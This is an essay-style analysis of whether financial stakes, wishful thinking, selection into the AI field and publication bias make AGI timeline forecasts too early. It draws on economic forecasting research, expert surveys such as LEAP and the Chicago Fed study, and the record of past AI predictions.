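Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms and other organisations gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from industrial corporations, which need them mainly for their own planning, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Those from independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, differed by 0.82 points.

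However, they erred in both directions. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the average, but less than 1% once the direction counted too. The errors largely cancelled out, and over the whole period the average forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Wanting publicity therefore makes forecasts extreme rather than optimistic. If publicity were the only reward in AI, some people would predict AGI next year, others would say never, and the average might be about right. For the average to be too early, somebody has to reward early dates in particular, as investors arguably do.

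The model also assumes that the prize goes to whoever turns out to be right, but nobody can yet award a prize for the date of AGI. Laster and colleagues mention another idea that fits AGI better, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis" after the card index that journalists once kept on their desks. Reporters call a forecaster known as a permanent optimist or pessimist whenever they need that view, whether or not the forecasts come true, so the forecaster has a reason never to move towards the middle.

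Economists disagree about whether strategy is the whole explanation. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann proposed that forecasters stray from the average because they are overconfident. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, a more recent paper, treats strategic motives as only one of several possible reasons why individual forecasters revise their predictions too much.

The closest parallel to the incentive argument comes from currency forecasts. In 1990 the economist Takatoshi Ito found that forecasters' predictions of the dollar-yen exchange rate tended to favour whatever would benefit their employers, so exporters and importers made different predictions. This supports P2, since it shows that a stake in the outcome can bias professional forecasts. Laster and colleagues found no such bias in growth forecasts, but they point out that the firms they studied can't be clearly divided into those that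 gain from growth and those that lose. An AI company is more like Ito's exporters, because it clearly gains from one answer. Ito could not tell whether the forecasters were slanting their numbers on purpose or believed what suited them.

### Wishes and lifetimes

People can be sincerely wrong about AI even when they could check by timing their work. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked with and without the AI tools of early 2025. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved enormously since, so the result is weak evidence about AI today, but it does show that honest, anonymous answers can be badly mistaken in AI's favour. The mistake need not have come from wishful thinking, because the programmers may simply have found the work less tiring.

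To detect motivated reasoning, a researcher needs to know what people want and check whether their forecasts follow it. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, so one check is whether people predict that life-extending technology will arrive before they are likely to die. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to achieve a kind of immortality by copying their minds into computers. She had collected people's public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two dates matched for each person.

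In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007), Kevin Kelly turned this into a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau: people predict that most of the technologies they hope for will arrive shortly before the end of their own expected lifetimes. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity himself. In half of the cases, the forecaster expected it before dying, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. Kelly thought Maes and Garreau were "onto something", but the rule is weak, because half of the cases break it.

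Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it on predictions of human-level AI. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A second test compared each person's age with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so the correlation would be close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017 in a later version of the same dataset, which is practically none.

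AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly affect predictions of AI, which goes a little too far. As AI Impacts notes, human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, so the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity. The hope of getting rich is even less likely to show up in this test, because a founder of 30 and an investor of 70 can both want AGI in three years. AI Impacts suggests a better test of whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

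Some people do not fit the simplest version of wishful thinking. Hubinger expects powerful AI early and thinks it may well kill everyone, which he would hardly want. He might still want his work on the danger to matter, and it matters more if the danger is close. But a theory of motivated reasoning that allows any wish as the motive is as hard to refute as the theory that every warning is marketing.

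Armstrong and Sotala also examined a more cynical rule, that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away. This is near enough to make the forecasters' work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 of 62, fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Lab leaders in 2026 who say "two to three years" lack that protection, because they will still be in their jobs and in the news when the time runs out.

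### A field of sincere optimists

Selection into the field can skew its forecasts even if nobody lies or thinks wishfully, and a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Imagine a large group of people who know the same facts about AI but differ in temperament. Their guesses of the number of years until AGI follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose that only those who guess under 30 years find the subject exciting enough to join the field.

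The first step is to express the cut-off in standard deviations from the average: z = (30 − 40)/20 = −0.5. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) the area under the curve to the left of z, which is the share of people who join. The slope of the curve at any point t is −t·φ(t), so adding up t·φ(t) over everyone to the left of z gives −φ(z). Dividing by the number of people there gives their average position, −φ(z)/Φ(z). Converted back into years, this is:

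average guess of members = 40 − 20 × φ(−0.5)/Φ(−0.5) = 40 − 20 × 0.352/0.309 ≈ 17

About 31% of the group joins, and the members expect AGI in 17 years on average, compared with 40 years for informed people as a whole. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, so an anonymous survey of every member would still give an average of 17 years. Increasing the number of members would not bring that average closer to 40.

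The members also agree more than informed people in general do. The standard deviation of their guesses is about 10 years, half that of the original group, because the cut-off has removed everyone who guessed a late date. To outsiders, this looks like expert consensus. Such agreement is also suspect because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors are likely to be related.

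The calculation overstates the effect in two ways. In a bell curve this wide, about 2% of people guess less than zero years, and leaving them out raises the members' average to 19. More importantly, people choose careers for many reasons, including salary, talent and the city they want to live in. If 31% still join, but guesses about AGI have a correlation of only 0.3 with willingness to join, the bias shrinks to 30% of its former size and the members' average becomes 33 years.

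Selection has probably affected founders more than recent recruits. When DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, a career in AGI offered little prestige outside a small circle and appealed mainly to people who thought AGI was achievable. A programmer who joins either company in 2026 may just want an interesting, well-paid job.

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts looked for this effect in a collection of public predictions and found a gap of about two decades between people working specifically on AGI and other AI researchers. The table below shows the medians for predictions made since 2000, taken from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The gap widens from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic.

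| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The percentages come from a separate analysis by Armstrong, who called the data "incredibly sparse". The statements made since 2000 include only 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and 6 by each of the remaining groups, spread over at least twelve years.

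AI Impacts adds a more fundamental caveat, that people who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more about it. This couldn't happen in the worked example, where everyone had the same facts, but we can't assume that about real researchers. The futurists' dates slightly favour selection, because they were as early as the AGI researchers' even though the futurists lacked the same technical knowledge, but six statements are too few to settle the question.

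Even if expertise explains none of the gap between the two groups, the bias may be smaller than the gap. In the worked example, the people who stay out of the field give an average estimate of 50 years, because the optimists have joined it. The groups are therefore 33 years apart, although the members' bias is only 23 years. For this reason, AI Impacts treats the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias. It expects most of the error to lie with the AGI researchers, because they are the smaller group and so the more unusual one.

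Until about 2016, the well-known answer to whether experts and laypeople predicted different dates was no. Armstrong and Sotala had concluded from 95 predictions that experts were "indistinguishable" from non-experts. This implied that experts know nothing useful about the date, but also that neither their stake in the field nor their choice of career affects what they say.

The conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts noticed that the published dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. Instead, eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". "Expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition. That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers the paper reported for experts and non-experts.

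The comparison had therefore put experts who gave reasons in the same group as most of the laypeople. It had also counted Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong replaced the comparison with the percentages in the table. These percentages differ clearly between the groups, although every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

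In 2026, after the correction, Sarma and colleagues quoted the original finding as evidence that AGI forecasts are unreliable, without mentioning the error. Their general caution is reasonable, since nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, but this finding does not support it.

Testing whether the field attracts optimists requires comparing researchers with people who know as much but chose other work. The 2018 GovAI survey therefore doesn't refute the idea, even though ordinary Americans expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive decades earlier than researchers did. People who fit the comparison are hard to find. The closest are the superforecasters on LEAP's panel and its experts from outside the AI industry, though they too agreed to spend their time forecasting AI.

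### Whose forecasts reach the public

Even if opinions in the field were perfectly balanced, outsiders could get the impression that researchers expect AI sooner than they do. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons, most of them innocent. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, and a publisher has a reason to print the result, while someone who expects it in a century will probably write about something else.

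People also tend to announce beliefs that they think others don't share. "Homeopathy works" once got more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably didn't reflect what most people thought. This habit should lead people to state very late dates for transformative AI as well as very early ones, much as the prospect of publicity leads economists to make extreme forecasts in both directions.

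Other distortions come from the way people collect predictions. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether it can pass for human in conversation. An early version of the dataset counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" names no date. The dataset also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years. They came from a group whose members had chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", and only the first answer went into the data. AI Impacts has since corrected at least some of these entries.

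The same thing can happen even if the collector makes no mistake. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will have to mention it, because it is part of the world they describe, while the other five can leave it out. Someone who collected the predictions from all ten books would find only the five early ones and put the median in the 2020s, although the median of all ten writers' expectations is about 2050.

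Surveys suffer less from these problems because they ask people for predictions instead of relying on those who volunteer them, and the answers are usually anonymous. In 2015, AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and estimated very roughly that the median dates in public statements were less than a decade earlier. That difference should reflect both deliberate exaggeration and the choice of who got heard, so before 2015 the two together probably shifted public predictions earlier by less than ten years. The effect could be larger now that AI companies are raising hundreds of billions of dollars.

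Surveys can also have selection effects if sceptics refuse to take part. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that one conference speaker "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and considered any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. To test whether such refusals had skewed the results, they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three did, and all three expected human-level machines earlier than the original respondents did on average. This is mildly reassuring, but the 25 who still didn't answer may have been the sceptics.

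Critics of AI are a selected group too. If the professional critics in the worked example are the people who guess more than 50 years, their average guess is 63, as far above the true average of 40 as the field's average is below it. A broadcaster who invites one person from each side will present a disagreement of 46 years. A listener who averages the two guesses will arrive at 40, but only because the two cut-offs are symmetrical. With three guests from the field and one critic, the average falls to 29 years. The broadcaster is unlikely to invite the informed people who guessed between 30 and 50 years, nearly two-fifths of the whole group, because they have neither joined the field nor become critics.

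## Whether people with more at stake give earlier dates

If stakes affect forecasts, people who gain a lot from an early date should give earlier dates than people who know as much about AI but gain less. Surveys allow a rough test, because company staff, academics and people whose careers don't depend on AI answer the same questions. Company staff and other experts have differed little in their answers, but there is a large gap between both groups and the heads of the companies.

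### Company staff and other experts

LEAP divides its 339 experts into computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these groups on 68 forecasts where it is clear whether a higher or lower answer means faster AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 comparisons (7.8%), while chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers concluded that the groups did not differ systematically, which casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI progress and industry staff are optimistic.

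With about 60 people in each group, a single comparison would usually miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. On the question about work hours assisted by AI, that is roughly four percentage points, on a median forecast of 18%. But if industry staff differed by that much on every forecast, more than a quarter of the 204 comparisons involving them should have been significant. Adding the chance results expected among the other groups gives a total of about 67, and Murphy and colleagues found fewer than half that many. Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so the count is an imprecise measure, but it makes a large and general industry bias unlikely.

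The industry group is less useful for judging people with very large stakes because only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 had ties to other leading developers or heavily funded AI companies. Staff of the leading labs made up 18% of the people invited to join LEAP but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave lab staff's answers extra weight to correct for this, and the main results barely changed, but weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who declined.

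LEAP also rewards accuracy, which gives company staff a reason to report what they believe, so its results are better evidence about sincere bias than about deliberate exaggeration.

Few superforecasters have careers that depend on AI, so their forecasts offer another comparison. These were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, implied less progress in 26% and implied more in 4%. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

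The superforecasters' lean towards slower progress fits the incentive argument, but most of LEAP's experts don't work for AI companies either. In response to LEAP's 2026 question about AGI itself, the superforecasters' median year was three years earlier than the experts'.

### The Chicago Fed survey

Someone can expect AI to improve quickly without expecting it to change the economy much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured the two beliefs separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Most of the results combine company staff and policy researchers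 into one group, "AI experts".

Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. Superforecasters gave 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%, and the public gave 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%.

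The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of rapid progress between 5% and 20%, close to the economists' range of 7% to 20%. This question is the survey's closest equivalent to asking for a date, and a career in AI seems to have made little difference to the answers. Members of the public, who have the least to gain, were more inclined to expect rapid progress than economists or superforecasters were.

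The groups differed more over what rapid progress would do to the economy. The table shows their median forecasts of annual US economic growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
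| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement attributes the AI experts' higher forecasts partly to "talking your own book", an investor's phrase for praising what you already own. The AI experts' 5.3% fits that explanation, but nearly half of them were policy researchers, whose jobs don't involve promoting an AI company's shares. The public's 4.5% is also closer to the AI experts' figure than to the economists'. If stakes explained the differences, the public's forecast should have been near the bottom, with the superforecasters'.

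AI experts also made forecasts that could make AI less appealing to the public. If progress is rapid, they expected unemployment of 8% in 2050, while economists expected 6%. They also expected a median household income of $95,000, compared with the economists' $100,000. These answers are hard to see as simple salesmanship, though they don't rule out bias, because investors might still like AI that replaces so many workers.

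Forecasts varied more within the groups than between them. For 2025–2029, if progress is rapid, the middle half of the economists forecast growth between 2.9% and 4.5%, while the medians of all four groups lay between 3.3% and 3.7%. Whether someone works on AI evidently matters less to their forecast than whatever makes economists disagree with each other.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They then removed some who did not meet their criteria. People willing to spend a day on paid forecasting may be unusual in ways that nobody measured. The sample also included only 27 company staff, too few to reveal anything but a very large bias. If the survey had asked for the year of AGI and the answers had a standard deviation of 20 years, company staff and economists would have had to differ by about 13 years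 for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Neither this survey nor LEAP reports how many shares its participants owned. An engineer may have sold all of their shares, and an economist may hold a lot of Nvidia stock through a pension. Job titles are therefore only a rough measure of how much someone has at stake, and errors in measuring a stake usually make its effect look smaller than it is.

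### Industry and academic researchers

AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers ought to provide a more powerful test, but Grace and colleagues do not give separate HLMI dates for industry and academia. They did use public information about a sample of respondents to check whether answers about HLMI were related to employer, seniority, citations, gender or region. Most were not significantly related. The exceptions they mention are gender, which was related to how extreme an outcome people expected, and region. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. No obvious financial motive explains that gap, so an equally large gap between company staff and academics would not prove one.

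Grace and colleagues compare how well industry and academic researchers expect HLMI to turn out. The median industry researcher gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, and the median academic gave 10%. For an outcome that was good on balance, the figures were 30% and 25%. Both groups gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, but people who expect AI to do good are presumably more willing to work for a company that builds it.

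As in LEAP, people with a clear stake were less likely to answer. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among people who ignored the invitation. Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 had the opposite problem. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of its 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and that this group was the keenest to take part. Only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who had built careers on AGI may therefore have pulled that survey's dates earlier, while today's surveys may miss some of the people with the most money at stake.

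Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on the dangers of AI, helped fund LEAP, the Chicago Fed survey and AI Impacts' survey. By the incentive argument, it gains from early dates, but the forecasts in LEAP and the Chicago Fed survey were much more cautious than the lab leaders'.

### The gap between lab leaders and everyone else

Writing about LEAP, *The Economist* said that some of the grandest claims about AI may come "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). LEAP's first results gave some reason to agree. Lab leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the experts did not expect it that soon.

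The contrast is sharpest on jobs. In August 2025 an X user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk replied that the estimates were "about right". Amodei had said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% that recent trends implied.

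Murphy and colleagues quoted some of the leaders' boldest public remarks, so they were comparing these with the middle of a large group. But the gap is too wide for the choice of quotations to explain. It could have arisen in at least three ways.

Having more at stake may change only what people say in public. An interview with Altman might persuade many investors, whereas an engineer's survey answers persuade none. This would explain why company staff give dates similar to other experts' in surveys while their bosses give earlier ones in public. It also implies that the leaders privately expect AGI later than they say, which nobody has tested.

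The people who lead the companies may instead have been unusually optimistic from the start. Founders were probably selected for optimism more strongly than staff, so they could give earlier dates than staff even if everyone were sincere.

Or the leaders may know more, since they see unreleased models and spending plans. Some of the experts' forecasts already look too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. As one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

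Mathematics brought a bigger surprise. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

Those misses show that the experts underestimated AI, but not that the leaders had inside knowledge, because an optimist with no information would also have come closer. If inside knowledge were the main reason leaders give early dates, research staff at the same labs should give early dates too, since they know much of what their bosses know. LEAP's industry group did not stand out for early dates, but it included only 20 people from the five leading companies, so the survey could easily have missed the effect.

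Comparing the leaders with one another holds knowledge roughly constant. In early 2025 Altman, Amodei and Musk were all raising money from outside investors, and all three gave dates before 2030. Hassabis, whose lab belongs to Google and can draw on its profits, said five to ten years. This pattern fits the incentive argument, but it rests on only four people, and Hassabis defines AGI more strictly. By October 2026 he had shortened his estimate to two to three years, although Google still owned his lab.

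The surveys therefore count against the broad incentive argument that everyone who builds or studies AI gives dates that are too early because early dates benefit them. They provide almost no evidence about the narrower suspicion that incentives shape lab leaders' public statements, because they reach very few lab leaders and don't measure what anyone tells investors.

### Share analysts and drug trials

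Researchers in other fields have measured how having a stake affects forecasts. Share analysts advise investors on which companies' shares to buy, and many work for banks that earn fees from those companies. In 1998 the accounting researchers Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols compared analysts whose bank had managed a company's share offering with analysts at unconnected firms. The connected analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth. But their earnings forecasts, which could soon be checked against the company's accounts, were not generally higher.

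Most of LEAP's early questions were about things that somebody will measure, such as test scores and taxi rides, so the answers resemble earnings forecasts. A date for AGI is more like a forecast of long-term growth, because it is vague and nobody can check it for years. Company staff could be unbiased on LEAP's measurable questions and still be biased about AGI.

In 1999, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that the effect could be large, using companies that had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Soon after each sale, analysts at the bank that had managed it issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere. Over a year, the shares they recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than shares recommended by unconnected analysts. Most of the banks made better recommendations about other banks' clients than about their own, so the connected analysts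 were not simply less skilled.

A company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the bank's analysts could be sincere, much like the optimists who start AI labs. In 2003 American regulators made the largest banks keep their analysts apart from the staff who win business from companies. Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that connected analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations after the change, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. If sincere optimism had been the whole explanation, the new rules should have made little difference.

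The evidence on drug trials is broader, and the average effect is smaller. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed many comparisons between industry-funded studies and others for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Industry-funded studies reported favourable results for a treatment 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

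Industry-funded studies did no worse on the usual checks of scientific method, so the bias probably enters through choices that those checks miss, such as the dose of the rival drug or which results to publish. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that about 90% of those funded by a manufacturer favoured that manufacturer's drug. Different companies' trials therefore contradicted each other about which drug was better.

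An AI company has similar freedom because it can choose how to define AGI and which tests to quote, so it could give a misleadingly early date without stating a false figure.

Both fields support P2, the premise that gains change what people say, but neither gives a number that applies to AI. Lundh and colleagues could compare thousands of studies, and Michaely and Womack could wait a year to see how the shares performed, but AGI will arrive at most once. An 18-point difference in share returns also can't be converted into a difference in years between forecasts.

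### A test for AI forecasts

A better study of AI forecasts would measure each person's financial stake directly and compare people who know roughly the same things. It would recruit research staff from the leading labs, former staff, and outside testers who have worked with unreleased models. Participants would first report what fraction of their wealth depends on AI companies. They would then use one fixed definition of AGI to give the probability that it arrives by each of several years, and forecast a few quantities that researchers could measure within a year.

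To detect deliberate exaggeration, the researchers would randomly assign participants to two groups. People in one group would know that their forecasts would appear under their own names. People in the other would answer in confidence and be paid for accuracy on the short-term questions. Earlier dates for AGI in the named group would show how having an audience affects forecasts. Some of that effect could come from wanting to please colleagues instead of investors, but if investors are the reason, the difference between the groups should be largest among people with the most shares.

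Sincere bias is harder to isolate, because people who doubt that AGI is near may be the first to sell their shares. Company rules that let staff sell only shares they have held for a set period could help, since two colleagues hired a few months apart may know the same things while only one can sell. The researchers would ask both colleagues for a date before and after the sale. If the one who was allowed to sell moved to a later date and the other did not, the stake had probably been affecting the forecast.

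A study would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a bias of five years when answers have a standard deviation of 20 years. The labs employ enough researchers, but would have to let them take part. There will never be 250 lab leaders, so each leader's private forecasts would have to be compared with what that leader tells investors. Leaders could give a sealed forecast every year to a trusted outsider, who would later publish it beside what they had told investors at the time.

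## How past forecasts turned out

Past AI forecasts have erred in both directions. The founders of the field predicted human-level machines decades too early, and people who distrust early dates for AGI often point to such failed predictions. But most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored since 2022 put AI's achievements too late. If every forecast had been too early, listeners could discount today's early dates without knowing anything about the forecasters' motives.

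### The founders' forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years and would write music critics admired. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Simon also said machines would handle the full range of problems that human minds can, but his only date for this was "a visible future", which is too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2016) traced these and many other early forecasts to their original sources.

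The mathematician I. J. Good was more precise. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one and so set off an "explosion", after which nobody would need to work. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed every human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than the central date of his 1959 guess.

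Some other famous forecasts are less clear than the versions people repeat. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, because machines would have a greater advantage elsewhere. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That doubt is reasonable, since HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers as well as better. But even in context, Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980 was badly wrong.

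The best-known forecast, which may be invented, appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970. The magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and later said that the journalist had made it up. The article does contain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and saying that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. But Minsky was an optimist. In an undisputed 1967 quotation, he wrote that "within a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating AI.

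Even a careful critic can make an overoptimistic forecast sound more extreme than it was. In 1988 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963. When Brooks returned to the professor's paper in 2025, he found a plan to build a larger neural network within a year and a hope that people would teach such machines in "the language of men" instead of programming them. Brooks admitted that he had overstated the claim, though he still thought it was decades premature.

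Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI and might have liked to hear that the old hype was milder than its reputation. But he quotes the original statements at length, so readers can check his interpretation, and he still concludes that AI's founders were too optimistic.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide to what the whole field believed. In it, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, and by most definitions the 42% were right.

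The forecasts that people remember came from the optimists. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the survey, which had a median of 50 years, with six public predictions from before 1980, all of which put AI less than 30 years away. A few prominent people had made the field sound much more hopeful than it was, as one would expect if people who predict early dates speak up more often than their colleagues.

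Some contemporaries were skeptical. In 1961 John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted he was no expert on computers, heard Minsky's bets about what machines would eventually do and asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

It is harder to say whether an outsider could have known whom to believe. Muehlhauser guesses that after more than 40 hours of study he would have sided with the sceptics, especially once he had read Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique, which he considers largely correct. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh also admire Dreyfus's critique, but they think the evidence available at the time favoured the AI researchers. They argue that, by any reasonable measure, the scientists who planned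 the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, should have been more reliable than a philosopher attacking it from outside.

### The loss of funding and the caution that followed

Governments eventually lost patience and cut funding. In 1966 an official US report found no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. A critical 1973 report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. The US Defense Department's research agency reduced its AI funding at about the same time.

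Historians disagree about how bad this was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept money coming in. But the historians Muehlhauser read agree that most researchers had become wary of optimistic forecasts by the mid-1970s. The collection of predictions he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

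The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. Japan's Fifth Generation project dates from this period. By 1986, one computer company was saving an estimated $40 million a year with an expert system that helped configure its orders. Senior researchers worried that the excitement would again end badly, and in 1984 a panel of them introduced the phrase "AI winter" as a warning.

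Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had earlier found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This is some of the best evidence for the incentive argument from any period, because a named insider was describing his own field. However, he didn't say that anyone had invented a date for human-level AI. He was also explaining why he now wanted less excitement, and by then the memory of lost funding gave researchers a reason to promise less.

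### Researchers and superforecasters since 2016

AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers about specific tasks as well as HLMI. Alexander checked their forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, when 32 of these tasks had forecasts from both 2016 and 2022. The 2016 researchers did very well. Their median forecast for when AI could write a high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. By his count, they dated six tasks too early and six too late.

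The 2022 researchers did much worse on the same questions. Nine of the tasks happened earlier than they had forecast. None happened later, but none could have by 2023, because the earliest date they had given for any task was 2024. The size of the errors is stronger evidence, since they had given eight of the nine tasks a less than 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey and could do five tasks that they had expected to be four to ten years away. They also forecast that AI would play poker at the level of a world champion in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

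Oddly, the researchers surveyed in 2022 forecast less accurately than those surveyed in 2016, despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander suspects that many of them gave an interval that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. Someone who always answered "seven years" for a history essay would have been right in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this pattern, since the median date moved three years later between the surveys, and it would have moved six if the interval had stayed the same.

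The favorable assessments of the 2016 survey's forecasts were also premature. Researchers surveyed that year expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI was doing so by 2026. The 2016 group had been accurate about the easier tasks, many of which they expected AI to do within ten years, but their forecast for this one was 40 years too late.

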